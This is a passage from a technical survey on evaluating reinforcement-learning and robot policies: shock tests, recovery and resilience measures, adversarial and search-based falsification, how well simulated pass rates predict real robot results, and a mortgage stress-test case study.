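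Differences in training may also explain some of the online gains. ATLA and ATLA-SA, two methods built on PPO, trained for about five million steps, while plain PPO trained for two million. Chen and colleagues kept this difference because ATLA's developers had used it, but how much the extra training helped is unclear. Another method, DR-SAC, varies physical parameters by up to 10% during training on the walking tasks. The mildest test settings are at the edge of that range, so DR-SAC, unlike the standard methods, had trained in similar conditions.

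A method's purpose did not reliably predict where it would perform best. DR-SAC, designed for changes in dynamics, performed best among the online methods under those changes and also when actions were delayed. ATLA-SA, which trains against an adversary that distorts observations, performed best under disturbed observations and under disturbed actions. These results suggest that robustness to one kind of disturbance can carry over to another, but developers cannot count on it.

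Combined disturbances lowered scores more than any single one. The strongest online and offline methods both fell below half of their undisturbed scores when several factors changed together in a hopping task and a pushing task. A test that changes one factor at a time, as the main experiment did, would miss this. The extreme versions that Packer and colleagues used change every factor at once, so they would miss the effect of changing just one.

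In one of two more advanced robot tasks that Chen and colleagues report, a robot arm had to open a drawer under 14 conditions outside the training ranges. With either method, DR-PPO or SPiDR-PPO, the arm opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes. It kept the strain on its joints within the safety limit in 84% of episodes with SPiDR-PPO and in none with DR-PPO.

The two methods achieve the task goal equally often, but DR-PPO's joint pass rate is 0%. SPiDR-PPO's must be between 83.6% and 84%, because it failed to open the drawer in only 0.4% of episodes.

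The other task, in which a humanoid robot had to walk, doesn't allow this calculation. Chen and colleagues measured the policies' average return under one set of conditions and survival under another, in which the robot's actions were delayed by 20 to 80 milliseconds. The two policies with the highest returns kept the robot upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of the delayed episodes. Nobody can work out from these figures how often a policy would meet requirements on both return and survival in the same episode.

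Chen and colleagues also tested a vision-language-action model, which controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. It kept 95% of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity but only 33% under the strongest image blur. Changing the brightness had almost no effect, although it altered the images about seven times as much as the blur did. The size of a change in the input therefore does not reliably predict its effect on the policy. Performance was measured by how closely the robot followed recorded demonstrations, so these percentages are not success rates either.

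### Learned policies for dams on the Nile

Water planners and reinforcement-learning researchers sometimes study the same kind of problem with different measures. Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management*, modelled four dams on the Nile. Each month for 20 years, a policy sets the percentage of water to release from each dam, based on the storage in the four reservoirs and the time of year. Its four objectives are to limit irrigation shortages in Egypt, limit them in Sudan, keep the water at the High Aswan Dam above the level needed to generate power, and produce hydropower in Ethiopia.

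Osika and colleagues compared three reinforcement-learning algorithms with EMODPS, a search method designed for water management. Each algorithm produced a set of policies with different trade-offs. The researchers scored each set by its hypervolume, the volume of the region of outcomes between a poor reference point and the best trade-offs in the set. The best reinforcement-learning algorithm reached 68% of EMODPS's hypervolume, and the other two reached about 10% and 1%.

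The learning algorithms may have had less simulated experience than EMODPS. They trained for 200,000 simulated months, while EMODPS evaluated 20,000 candidate policies, or 4.8 million months if each evaluation covered the full 20 years. Osika and colleagues chose both limits by observing when the results stopped improving, so more training might not have closed the performance gap.

Hypervolume and the pass rate can lead to different choices. Suppose two objectives are each scored from 0 to 1, with a reference point of zero for both. One algorithm finds two policies, which score (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1), for a combined hypervolume of 0.36. Another finds a single policy that scores (0.55, 0.55), for a hypervolume of about 0.30. The first algorithm has the higher hypervolume, but if both objectives must reach 0.5, only the second has found an acceptable policy.

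Pass rates would also give each Nile policy its own score, which the three countries could use to compare individual policies instead of algorithms.

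## Shock tests: sudden disturbances during a run

A shock test imposes an abrupt disturbance during a run and checks whether the policy still meets the requirements or recovers and meets them again. For example, a walking robot that carries a heavy load from the start of a run can settle into a slower gait. If the same load drops onto it in mid-stride, it may fall, even though it could have walked with the load after regaining its balance. Varying the robot's weight only at the start of each episode cannot reveal this weakness.

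### Changes before, during and between runs

Wibowo and colleagues distinguish changes between training and use from changes during ongoing interaction. In their grid-world experiments, the change came between two episodes, and learning continued afterwards. In a shock test of a finished policy, the change comes within an episode and the policy stays fixed, so it can recover only through its existing reactions to what it observes.

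A sudden event can be part of ordinary conditions. Wibowo and colleagues treat obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule as ordinary, and count only a new rule, such as random moves, as a change. If a simulator's weather model already includes gusts, random sampling will produce them at their usual frequency, whereas a shock test makes one occur in every run.

### Designing a shock

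The tester chooses what a shock hits, its size, start time and duration, and how many shocks occur. Glossop (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, tried many combinations on a simulated cart that balances a pole. Glossop applied a force to the top of the pole, added a force to the cart so that the push it received differed from the one the policy commanded, or falsified the positions and speeds that the policy observed.

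When a sudden force persists, the policy has to balance the pole under new conditions, whereas after a force that lasts only two steps it has to return to the old balance. Glossop's policies withstood larger forces when they lasted two steps than when they persisted. False observations that lasted two steps had no visible effect, even when they were very large, but all the policies had difficulty balancing the pole when the observation error rose and fell repeatedly in a sawtooth pattern.

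The timing of a disturbance can matter as much as its size, because a pole that is already leaning is easier to topple. Glossop started every persistent disturbance two steps into the run and used a single starting state, so the results apply only to that timing and state.

Random timing avoids this problem. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, used it to test a power-grid controller. At each five-minute step, a new disturbance starts with a fixed probability p and lasts 30 minutes on average, so disturbances can overlap. About one is active at any time when p = 20%, and about six when p = 100%.

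Repeated shocks are a harder test than a single one. A policy that passes 95% of single-shock runs would pass about 54% of runs with 12 shocks if the outcome of each shock were independent of the others. The rate could be lower if shocks often arrive before the policy has recovered from the previous one.

### Pass rates by shock size

To include shocks in the pass rate, the analyst treats the shock's size, timing and duration as part of the scenario and samples them along with everything else. If p(m) is the pass rate for shocks of size m and q(m) is the sampling density of sizes, then

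pass rate = ∫ p(m) q(m) dm

The curve p(m) contains more information than this average. Suppose a tester draws pushes uniformly between 0 and 10 newtons. Controller A withstands every push up to 6 newtons and none above, while controller B withstands 60% of pushes at every size. Both have a pass rate of 60%. If pushes in use never exceed 5 newtons, A passes every time and B still passes 60% of the time. If pushes in use are spread evenly between 5 and 10 newtons, A's pass rate falls to 20% and B's stays at 60%. A reader with the curves can calculate the pass rate for any distribution of sizes without running new tests.

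Some of Glossop's results resemble controller A's. Under a persistent force on the cart, the policy trained with PPO kept its score until the force exceeded 5 newtons, then its score fell sharply. At 4.5 newtons it still balanced the pole, while a policy trained with SAC, another standard algorithm, did not. But under continuous random noise on the pole, the scores of all four policies declined steadily. The other two policies had trained against simulated adversaries that tried to destabilise them, which gave them no general advantage, although one scored highest when the noise affected the cart's push.

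These scores are average returns, which can be higher when a run fails quickly. Under large persistent forces, the SAC policy scored slightly higher than the others because its runs ended after few steps. A pass rate that required keeping the pole up for all 250 steps would count each of those runs as a failure.

If few runs include a shock, a policy can fail in all of them and still have a high overall pass rate, so the analyst should also report the pass rate for those runs alone.

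### What counts as a pass after a shock

The strictest requirement allows no breach. A more lenient one allows a breach if the policy recovers within a set time. The analyst must then specify how long the requirement must stay met to count as a recovery, because a water level that hovers around its limit could otherwise "recover" dozens of times. The run must also continue long enough after the last shock to show whether the policy recovers in time.

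Hashimoto, Loucks and Stedinger (1982), in *Reliability, Resiliency, Robustness, and Vulnerability Criteria for Water Resource Systems*, define three measures for a system that moves between satisfactory states, S, and failure states, F:

- **Reliability** is the share of time the system spends in a satisfactory state, P(Xₜ ∈ S).
- **Resilience** is the chance that a failing system recovers in the next time step, P(Xₜ₊₁ ∈ S | Xₜ ∈ F). It equals one divided by the average length of a failure.
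- **Vulnerability** is the average severity of the worst moment in each failure, Σⱼ sⱼeⱼ, where sⱼ is the severity of failure state j and eⱼ is the probability that j is the worst state reached.

They mention but do not adopt another definition of reliability, the probability that no failure occurs within a fixed period. If a run passes only when no requirement is breached, the pass rate estimates that probability.

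Two policies can have the same pass rate and recover very differently. Suppose a city tests two policies for its water supply in ten simulated runs of 100 days, each with a pump failure. Both policies meet demand throughout six of the runs. In the other four, each has one continuous shortage:

| Run | A: days of shortage | A: worst shortfall | B: days of shortage | B: worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
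| 7 | 2 | 40% | 10 | 10% |
| 8 | 3 | 50% | 14 | 10% |
| 9 | 3 | 50% | 20 | 15% |
| 10 | 4 | 60% | 36 | 25% |

Policy A delivers as much as it can until the water runs low, then cuts supply sharply for a few days. Policy B starts rationing early, so its shortages are milder but last longer.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, no shortage allowed | 60% | 60% |
| Pass rate, recovery within 3 days | 90% | 60% |
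| Pass rate, recovery within 7 days | 100% | 60% |
| Pass rate, recovery within 14 days | 100% | 80% |
| Reliability | 98.8% | 92.0% |
| Resilience, per day | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Vulnerability | 50% | 15% |

A recovery limit of seven days favors A. If the city instead allows 40 days but no shortfall above 30%, B passes all ten runs and A passes only six. A recovery requirement therefore needs to limit severity as well as time, unless the city doesn't care how deep the shortfall is.

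### Giving up after a failure

Hashimoto and colleagues also show how maximising reliability can make failures worse. They simulated a small reservoir that should supply 45 million cubic metres of irrigation water each summer. If the release R falls short of the target T, the loss is [(T − R)/T]^β; otherwise it is zero. They calculated the best release policy for several values of β and simulated each policy for 10,000 years. The last column below is calculated from their average losses.

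| β | Summers that meet the target | Average shortfall in a failing summer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | about 94% |
| 1 | 87% | about 19% |
| 2 | 62% | about 9% |
| 7 | 15% | about 15% |

At β = 0, every shortfall carries the same penalty, so the best policy is the one that meets the target in the most summers. When it cannot deliver the full amount, it releases as little as possible and saves the water for the following year. At β = 1, the policy delivers whatever is available. This lowers the share of summers that meet the target by six percentage points, but in summers that miss it, farmers receive about four fifths of their water instead of almost none.

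When β is above 1, the policy sometimes holds water back even when it could meet the target, to prevent a larger shortfall later. Above β = 2, it does this so often that both reliability and vulnerability get worse. Hashimoto and colleagues consider values between 1 and 2 realistic.

A policy trained to maximise a strict pass rate has the same incentive as the one at β = 0. Once it breaches a requirement, the run has failed, and nothing it does afterwards can change its score. Credit for recovery would give the policy a reason to limit the damage.

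### False readings in a power grid

Tjhay and colleagues measured robustness and resilience separately. They tested a reinforcement-learning controller that changes the connections in a small simulated grid to keep lines from overloading. The grid ran normally, but they altered the measurements the controller received. They averaged the results over 35 episodes, each lasting up to 8,064 five-minute steps (28 days).

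The false readings came from three sources. The first imitated faulty equipment by setting randomly chosen measurements to zero or multiplying them by a random factor. The second changed the measurements by up to 10% at every step to make the controller's preferred action look worse. The third was an attacker that had learned by trial and error when and how to interfere. It could set as many as three readings to zero or a very large number, or alter them by up to 10% to provoke a particular action.

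Tjhay and colleagues measured robustness by comparing the controller's reward and survival time with those in undisturbed runs. Both mostly stayed above 90% of their undisturbed values under the first two kinds of interference, except when a new random fault started at every step. Both fell below 30% under the learned attacker.

| | Random faults, p = 20% | Random faults, p = 100% | Changes of up to 10% at every step | Learned attacker |
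|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions changed per 1,000 steps | 6.1 | 33.7 | 1.7 | 53.4 |
| Steps until reward is lowest | 479 | 431 | 476 | 424 |
| Steps from lowest to highest later reward | 527 | 405 | 467 | 518 |
| Steps for the grid's state to recover | 331 | 304 | 452 | 1,057 |

The recovery times for reward are similar in all four columns, even though the learned attacker did far more damage. One reason may be that Tjhay and colleagues measure the time from the lowest reward to the highest reward after it, which gives a number even if performance never returns to normal. Their other measure, which compares the state of the grid with that in an undisturbed run, separates the cases better. By this measure, recovery took about 28 hours under random faults at p = 20% and almost four days under the learned attacker.

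A larger disturbance doesn't always take longer to overcome. In one episode with the learned attacker, the grid's state took about 20 steps to return to normal after a large deviation but about 200 steps after a smaller one.

None of these figures is a pass rate, and the averages alone can't be used to calculate one. Tjhay and colleagues propose working with grid operators to set thresholds for deciding whether a controller is safe to use. They could then count how many episodes meet those thresholds.

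### Recovery through further learning

In Wibowo and colleagues' grid-world experiments, the average success rates after each change give no information about whether performance was rising or falling at the end. Wibowo and colleagues therefore also calculate a shift adaptation score between 0 and 1:

score = √(Z_final × Z_end) / [1 + (T/H)(1 − G)(1 − Z_end)]

Z_final is the average success rate after the change, adjusted towards the pre-change average, and Z_end is the success rate at the end. T is the recovery time, H is the number of episodes after the change (150), and G is the improvement from the lowest point to the end. Slow recovery lowers the score, especially if performance is still poor at the end.

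| Source of change | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Observation | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Policy implementation | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Dynamics | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Reward | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

DQN scored higher after the change in dynamics than after the change in policy implementation, even though its average success rate was lower (80% versus 87%). It finished at 91% after the change in dynamics and 77% after the change in implementation. Many of the differences between algorithms are uncertain, because each score is an average of only five runs and the runs varied widely.

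The recovery times need careful reading. Wibowo and colleagues count an algorithm as recovered when its success rate reaches 90%, but PPO succeeded in only 73% of episodes before the change, so it had to perform better than it had before the change to count as recovered. They count runs that needed no recovery as 0 episodes and runs that never recovered as 150. Two runs of the first kind and three of the second would average exactly 90, a figure that appears three times in the results.

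The 50-episode averaging also hides the immediate effect of a change, because one new episode can lower a success rate by at most two percentage points. DQN's success rate dropped by exactly that much in the first episode after the starting position changed, which implies that all five runs failed immediately. The averaging can also lengthen measured recovery times. If an algorithm fails ten episodes in a row and then succeeds in every one, its average doesn't return to 90% until the 55th episode.

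### Abrupt changes in the REBA tests

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *REBA*, tested a planner that chooses each action by simulating possible futures from its estimate of the current state. In two tasks it had to patrol three locations repeatedly while avoiding hazards, and in a third it had to reach a goal in three dimensions. A patrol trial succeeded if the planner completed at least one round without a safety violation.

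| Conditions | Successes | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three ordinary tasks | 19 of 20 | 76–99% |
| Fixed obstacles, noisier sensors | 17 of 20 | 64–95% |
| Fixed obstacles, noisier movement | 18 of 20 | 70–97% |
| Moving obstacles, shorter sensor range | 16 of 20 | 58–92% |
| Faster obstacles, noisier movement | 18 of 20 | 70–97% |
| Position estimate with two separate peaks | 17 of 20 | 64–95% |
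| Abrupt changes in dynamics, occasional very large noise | 12 of 20 | 39–78% |

Most of these conditions apply from the start of the run. Only the last row includes abrupt changes during the run, and it has the lowest success rate. Comparing its 12 successes with 19 in an ordinary task gives a p-value of about 0.02 in Fisher's exact test, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Comparing 16 successes with 19 gives about 0.34, so 20 trials are too few to establish that the shorter sensor range lowered the success rate. The trials in the last row also had very large noise, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the abrupt changes.

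The planner kept using its original model of movement after the dynamics changed. It represents its position by 300 weighted guesses, and their effective share fell from 61% in the ordinary task with fixed obstacles to 24% in the last row. Fewer guesses therefore had most of the weight, which made the position estimate less reliable.

The success criterion is also lenient. With moving obstacles, the shorter sensor range reduced the average number of completed rounds from 11.2 to 7.5, a drop of a third, while successes fell only from 19 to 16. Successes would probably have fallen more if the criterion had required eight rounds.

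### Searching for the worst shock

Random shocks are inefficient for finding rare failures. If 0.1% of possible shocks make a policy fail, 1,000 random tests have a 37% chance of missing all of them. A search that uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next one may find such a shock much sooner. *RL Robustness Analysis* (2024) uses this kind of search on driving policies, varying steering, friction and sensor noise, and finds failures that standard evaluation missed.

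In *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025) developed a way to search for violations of safety requirements. They summarise a policy's recorded behaviour as a graph and check the graph with a program called Storm. They then run the policy from the states with the highest estimated risk, altering these states to reach situations that the recorded data cover poorly.

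With a budget of 100 episodes, the search found 94 violations in a maze task and 86 in a navigation task, compared with 5 to 11 per task for Storm. The search found its first violation in the first episode. As with the difficult Atari situations, these counts are not failure rates for ordinary use. The published algorithm records a violation when a learned estimate of risk exceeds a threshold, not when the robot hits a wall.

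The number of violations also gives little information about how many different faults a policy has, and a developer might learn more from a few unrelated failures than from many versions of the same one. In a simulated insulin-dosing task, DRLFuzz found 100 violations, more than Le and colleagues' method. But its violations were closer to the recorded data, and the average distance between pairs of them was about half as large (35 against 72).

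Repeating a search after a repair can show whether the repair helped. When Le and colleagues added a backup policy that takes over when the estimated risk is high, the number of violations found fell from 94 to 63 in the maze and from 86 to 57 in the navigation task. Part of this improvement may be circular, because the backup policy responds to the same risk estimate that the search uses to identify violations. Storm found no violations after the repair, although the search still did, so relying on Storm alone would have been misleading.

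Le and colleagues also prove a limit on the chance of missing a violation. The proof assumes that every unsafe path either appears in the graph or starts in a state marked as high-risk. Without independent evidence for that assumption, a search that finds no violations does not show that the policy is safe.

The choice between random shocks and a learned attacker depends on the source of the danger. A grid operator concerned about faulty meters needs to know how often ordinary faults cause trouble. Random shocks can estimate this if the sampled faults match those that occur in use. The frequency of harmful shocks in a random sample is of little use for judging a deliberate attack, because the attacker will look for those shocks. Tjhay and colleagues' results with a learned attacker are more relevant there, though a better attacker could do more damage. The tester also has to limit the attacker's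 powers, since an attacker that can falsify every reading without limit could probably defeat any controller.

An analyst can combine the two methods by using a search to locate a dangerous region and then sampling randomly inside and outside it. Suppose the region contains 1% of the shocks expected in use. If the policy fails 200 of 500 random tests inside the region and none of 500 outside it, the estimated overall failure rate is 0.01 × 40% + 0.99 × 0%, or 0.4%. However, the failure rate outside the region could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. Most of the remaining uncertainty therefore comes from shocks outside the region, where the search found nothing, and reducing it requires more random tests there.

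## Whether simulated pass rates predict results in the real world

Nearly all the pass rates discussed so far come from simulators. Robotics researchers can check theirs by running the same policies on a physical robot, and several groups did so in 2025 and 2026. The policies often ranked in roughly the same order in simulation as on the robot, but their success rates could differ by 30 percentage points. Such checks are much harder for reservoirs and other systems planned decades ahead.

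### The same policies in both settings

The SO-101 is a small 3D-printed robot arm whose parts cost about $120 to $150. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) built a simulated copy of one such arm and its surroundings. The arm had to put objects in a bin, place an object next to another or between two others, or move an object in a given direction.

Hickok compared five policies. Four were learned models fine-tuned only on simulated demonstrations. In the fifth, the language model GPT-6.1 Sol wrote code to control the arm and used one of those four models, Galaxea 0.5, for grasping. Each policy attempted the same 45 layouts once in simulation and once on a real table.

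| Policy | Simulation | Real robot | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 38 of 45 (84%) | 29 of 45 (64%) | −20 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 of 45 (67%) | 24 of 45 (53%) | −13 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 of 45 (56%) | 11 of 45 (24%) | −31 |
| π0.5 | 22 of 45 (49%) | 8 of 45 (18%) | −31 |
| MolmoAct2 | 11 of 45 (24%) | 7 of 45 (16%) | −9 |

The five policies rank in the same order in simulation and on the real robot. Two unrelated rankings of five policies would match only once in 120 times, so the simulator clearly gives some information about the real order. The perfect match is still partly luck, because π0.5 and MolmoAct2 are only one real success apart. The top policy's lead is also uncertain. On the real robot, GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 succeeded on ten layouts where Galaxea 0.5 alone failed, and failed on five where Galaxea 0.5 alone succeeded. McNemar's test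 gives p = 0.30 for this difference.

The simulated success rates were poor predictors of the real ones. GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated episodes but in only three of nine real ones. Hickok attributes much of the trouble with the bin tasks to the real bin, which was far lighter than the simulated one and easier to knock out of place. Many of the larger objects were also simulated at 70% to 90% of their real size.

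Hickok suggests treating simulated success rates as an upper bound, but some simulators underestimate real success. *DREAM* (2026) tested three policies on two tasks in a simulated reconstruction of the real scene. The simulated ranking matched the real one on both tasks, but simulated success was 7 to 14 points below real success in all cases but one. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) used a video-generating model in place of a physics simulator. The model accurately ranked eight versions of a policy over 80 combinations of scene and instruction, but it also predicted success rates that were too low. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), by contrast, predicted and real success rates differed by 2.41 points on average.

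A developer therefore has to measure the error of each simulator, and one correction may not work for every policy. Hickok's simulated rates were 21 points too high on average. Subtracting 21 points from each would predict 35% for GR00T N1.7, which achieved 24%, and about 4% for MolmoAct2, which achieved 16%.

### How researchers measure agreement

Most of these studies report Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when the simulated and real rates lie on a rising straight line. The correlation can be high even if every simulated rate is far from the real one. It was 0.90 for Hickok's five policies, and 0.98 and 0.99 for the two tasks in *DREAM*. However, *DREAM* compared only three policies per task, and two unrelated rankings of three policies would match by chance one time in six.

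Spearman's correlation compares only rankings, so it treats a swap of two neighboring policies the same whether their real success rates are close or far apart. The mean maximum rank violation, which *SimFoundry* (2026) and many similar studies report, also reflects how far apart the misranked policies really are. For each policy, the analyst finds the others that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, takes the largest difference between its real success rate and any of theirs, and then averages these differences over all policies. Suppose three policies really succeed in 80%, 50% and 45% of trials. If the simulator swaps the last two, the violation is (0 + 5 + 5)/3, or about 3 percentage points. If it swaps the first two, the violation is (30 + 30 + 0)/3, or 20 points.

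Combining results from different tasks can make simulated pass rates appear to match real ones better than they do. Suppose policy A succeeds in 90% of real-world trials on an easy task and 20% on a hard one, while policy B succeeds in 80% and 10%. If the simulated rates are 80% and 10% for A and 90% and 20% for B, they rank the policies in the wrong order on both tasks, yet Pearson's correlation over the four pairs is 0.96. The correlation is high because both policies do much better on the easy task than on the hard one, in simulation as in the real world.

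*H2RBench* (2026) pools 16 combinations of method and task in this way, because rankings of only four methods per task were unstable. It also reports rank violations within each task, which would expose the problem. *X2Real* (X Square Robot, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.84 for a model trained only on real data. A correlation for one model can show that a simulator predicts which tasks are harder, but not that it predicts which policy is better.

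### Changed objects, lighting and layouts

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators with the same physical robot. The researchers tested five vision-language-action policies on nine tabletop tasks, in 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real runs. They changed the scene's appearance (such as its lighting), the layout, the wording of the instruction, or the objects. The table gives Spearman's correlation between each simulator's ranking and the ranking from the real runs.

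| Simulator | Appearance | Layout | Wording | New objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| SIMPLER | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | not tested | 0.40 |

When the wording changed, VLA-Arena's ranking exactly matched the real one, but when the appearance changed, the two rankings were unrelated. REALM and VLA-Arena were somewhat better at identifying the best policy than these averages suggest. Both ranked π0.5 first under all four changes, and it came first on the real robot under three of them. Under changed appearance, GR00T N1.7 came first on the real robot.

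Some of the disagreement must be due to chance. The researchers ran five real trials per policy, task and type of change, so each policy had at most 45 trials per type of change across the nine tasks. A success rate near 50% from 45 trials has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the real-world rankings are uncertain too.

The simulators also differed in which changes lowered success most. On the real robot, new objects had the largest effect, followed by new layouts. REALM reproduced this order, but in VLA-Arena new layouts lowered success far more than new objects did. A developer who relied on VLA-Arena might therefore collect more training data on layouts when data on objects was needed more. Briefly fine-tuning the policies on data from REALM raised REALM's average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.875.

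Other comparisons cover only conditions like those in the simulator's training data. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), simulated and real scores correlated strongly on four tasks, but the 20 starting arrangements per task came from the simulator's training distribution.

### When the requirement includes safety

*MANIGUARD* (2026) measures task success and safety separately. In one task, a robot arm had to take an object from a crowded table without dropping or toppling anything. In the other, it had to open a drawer without knocking over an object in the way. The researchers ran three policies 30 times each in simulation and on a real arm, first in the ordinary scene and then with a recoloured target or relocated objects. The percentages below combine the three policies and are calculated from the published counts.

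| Task and conditions | Task completed: simulated, real | Safety rule broken: simulated, real | Completed safely: simulated, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded table, ordinary | 63%, 56% | 0%, 4% | 63%, 53% |
| Crowded table, changed | 46%, 54% | 0%, 59% | 46%, 23% |
| Drawer, ordinary | 26%, 28% | 30%, 32% | 23%, 28% |
| Drawer, changed | 11%, 11% | 21%, 41% | 9%, 9% |

Across the 12 combinations of policy, task and conditions, the correlation between simulated and real rates was 0.91 for task success and 0.88 for safe success, but only 0.09 for safety violations. On the crowded table under changed conditions, the real robot completed the task more often than the simulated one, but completed it safely only half as often. A developer would have had no warning of this, because none of the simulated runs on that table broke a safety rule.

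A program judged safety in the simulator from exact positions and contacts, while a human operator judged it on the real arm. The real scenes also matched the simulated ones only approximately. Stricter judging probably doesn't explain most of the difference, though, because the operator recorded only four violations in 90 ordinary runs at the crowded table, compared with 53 in 90 changed runs.

### Running a physical test

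Physical trials take time and supervision, so researchers run far fewer of them than simulated ones. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), a group at the Toyota Research Institute ran 50 real trials and 200 simulated ones per task, policy and set of conditions. Someone also has to recreate each starting arrangement by hand for a physical trial. The team's operators overlaid a picture of the desired scene on the live camera image and moved the objects until the two matched.

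Lighting, camera positions and wear on parts can change between trials. If a laboratory tests one policy on Monday and another on Friday, it can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the policies or from changed conditions. The TRI team therefore set up one arrangement at a time and ran every policy on it in random order before moving on. Hickok alternated the four learned policies in blocks and compared the camera view with a reference image before every episode. Over 225 episodes, the camera view shifted by at most 2.6 pixels and the brightness changed by at most 7%. Laboratories can also repeat old trials to check for changes. Kress-Gazit and colleagues discovered this way that their shirt-folding policy had stopped working after the laboratory was reorganised.

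People also disagree about what counts as success. Three members of Kress-Gazit's team watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two called it a failure and one called it a success. The team recommends writing down the full criterion in advance, including what should happen to the cup, and having someone other than its author score the runs. The scorer shouldn't know which policy is running, since knowing could affect both the judging and how carefully the scene is reset.

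At the Toyota Research Institute, other people rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real runs and disagreed with the recorded result in 2.31% of them. This disagreement rate is much smaller than the sampling error, which is about 13 percentage points either way for a success rate of 50% in 50 trials.

Descriptions of failures add information that a success rate leaves out. One of Kress-Gazit's pancake policies succeeded in only 4 of 23 runs. It flipped the pancake in all 23 but usually failed when lifting it afterwards, so a developer can concentrate on the lifting step.

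Such descriptions can also help test a simulator. Hickok trained one GR00T N1.6 policy on real demonstrations and another on simulated ones, then ran the first on a real robot and the second in simulation on 906 matched episodes. When the task was to place or move an object relative to others and the objects were familiar, misplacement accounted for 69% of failures on the real robot and 62% in simulation. With unfamiliar kinds of object, most failures in both settings came from choosing the wrong object or failing to grasp it. The two policies failed for similar reasons, although their overall success rates were 61% on the real robot and 45% in simulation.

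Researchers can also choose their few trials more carefully. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) fits a statistical model of how success depends on the conditions, and uses it to select the most informative set of conditions to test next. To get a pass rate for ordinary use, the analyst still has to weight the model's predictions by how often each set of conditions occurs.

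### Two causes of a wrong prediction

A simulated pass rate can be wrong because the simulator misrepresents the system or because the sampling distribution misrepresents how often conditions occur. In the earlier reservoir example, policy A passes in the simulator if drought severity x is at most 0.8 and flood severity y is at most 0.9. Suppose the simulator underestimates evaporation, so the real reservoir can cope only with droughts up to 0.7, and severe droughts are more likely than the analyst assumed, with drought severity having density 2x.

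| | Droughts as sampled | Droughts as they occur |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated reservoir | 72% | 57.6% |
| Real reservoir | 63% | 44.1% |

The analyst predicts 72% and the true rate is 44.1%. In general, let m(s) be the probability of passing scenario s in the simulator and r(s) the probability in reality, and let f be the sampling distribution and g the actual one. Then

real rate − simulated rate = ∫ [r(s) − m(s)] g(s) ds + ∫ m(s) [g(s) − f(s)] ds

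The first integral is the simulator's error, here −13.5 points, and the second is the error from sampling, −14.4 points. The split depends on which error is corrected first. Correcting the simulator first would attribute −9 points to it and −18.9 points to the sampling, so an analyst who can calculate all four numbers should report them all.

To check the sampling distribution, the analyst compares recorded conditions with the sampled ones. Here, half of the actual droughts would exceed 0.71, compared with 29% of the sampled ones. To check the simulator, the analyst replays the recorded conditions in it and compares the outcomes. These would differ for droughts between 0.7 and 0.8, which the simulated reservoir copes with and the real one doesn't. If the replayed outcomes match reality but the overall pass rates differ, the error is in the sampling distribution.

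Hickok's comparison is a replay of this kind, since both settings used the same layouts. Of the 67 episodes with different outcomes, 57 succeeded only in simulation and 10 only on the real robot, an imbalance that differences in layout can't explain. Whether a mismatch counts as an error in the simulator or in the sampling depends on what the analyst varied. The light bin's simulated weight was fixed at the wrong value, which is a simulator error, but it would have been a sampling error if Hickok had sampled the weight from a range that made light bins too rare.

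Simulated and real pass rates can differ because the two tests use different rules, so an analyst should check the rules before looking for other causes. A team at the Toyota Research Institute found that robots turned a mug the right way up more often in reality than in simulation. The simulator stopped each run at a time limit, whereas a human operator decided when to stop the real runs. When the team cut the real runs off at the simulator's limit, the real success rate fell to a level similar to the simulated one.

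### A stress test that two mortgage companies passed

Researchers were able to examine both causes after the US government took over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which hold or guarantee a large share of US home mortgages. From 2002, their regulator, OFHEO, required them to hold enough capital to survive ten years of heavy mortgage losses in two scenarios, one with rising and one with falling interest rates. Both companies passed in all 24 quarters in which the rule applied. In September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

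In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen reconstructed the test for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about 75% of the companies' business. OFHEO had estimated its model of mortgage defaults from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it, although lending practices had changed. During the crisis, actual defaults were four to five times as high as the model predicted. The scenarios were also too mild. They had house prices rising for the first ten quarters and later falling 11% from their peak, while actual prices fell 18%.

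Frame and colleagues then replaced parts of the test. With a regularly updated model that included borrowers' credit scores and loan documentation, the test would have revealed a shortage of capital about a year earlier. If it had also used actual house prices after 2006, it would have revealed the shortage at the end of 2006, almost two years before the government stepped in.

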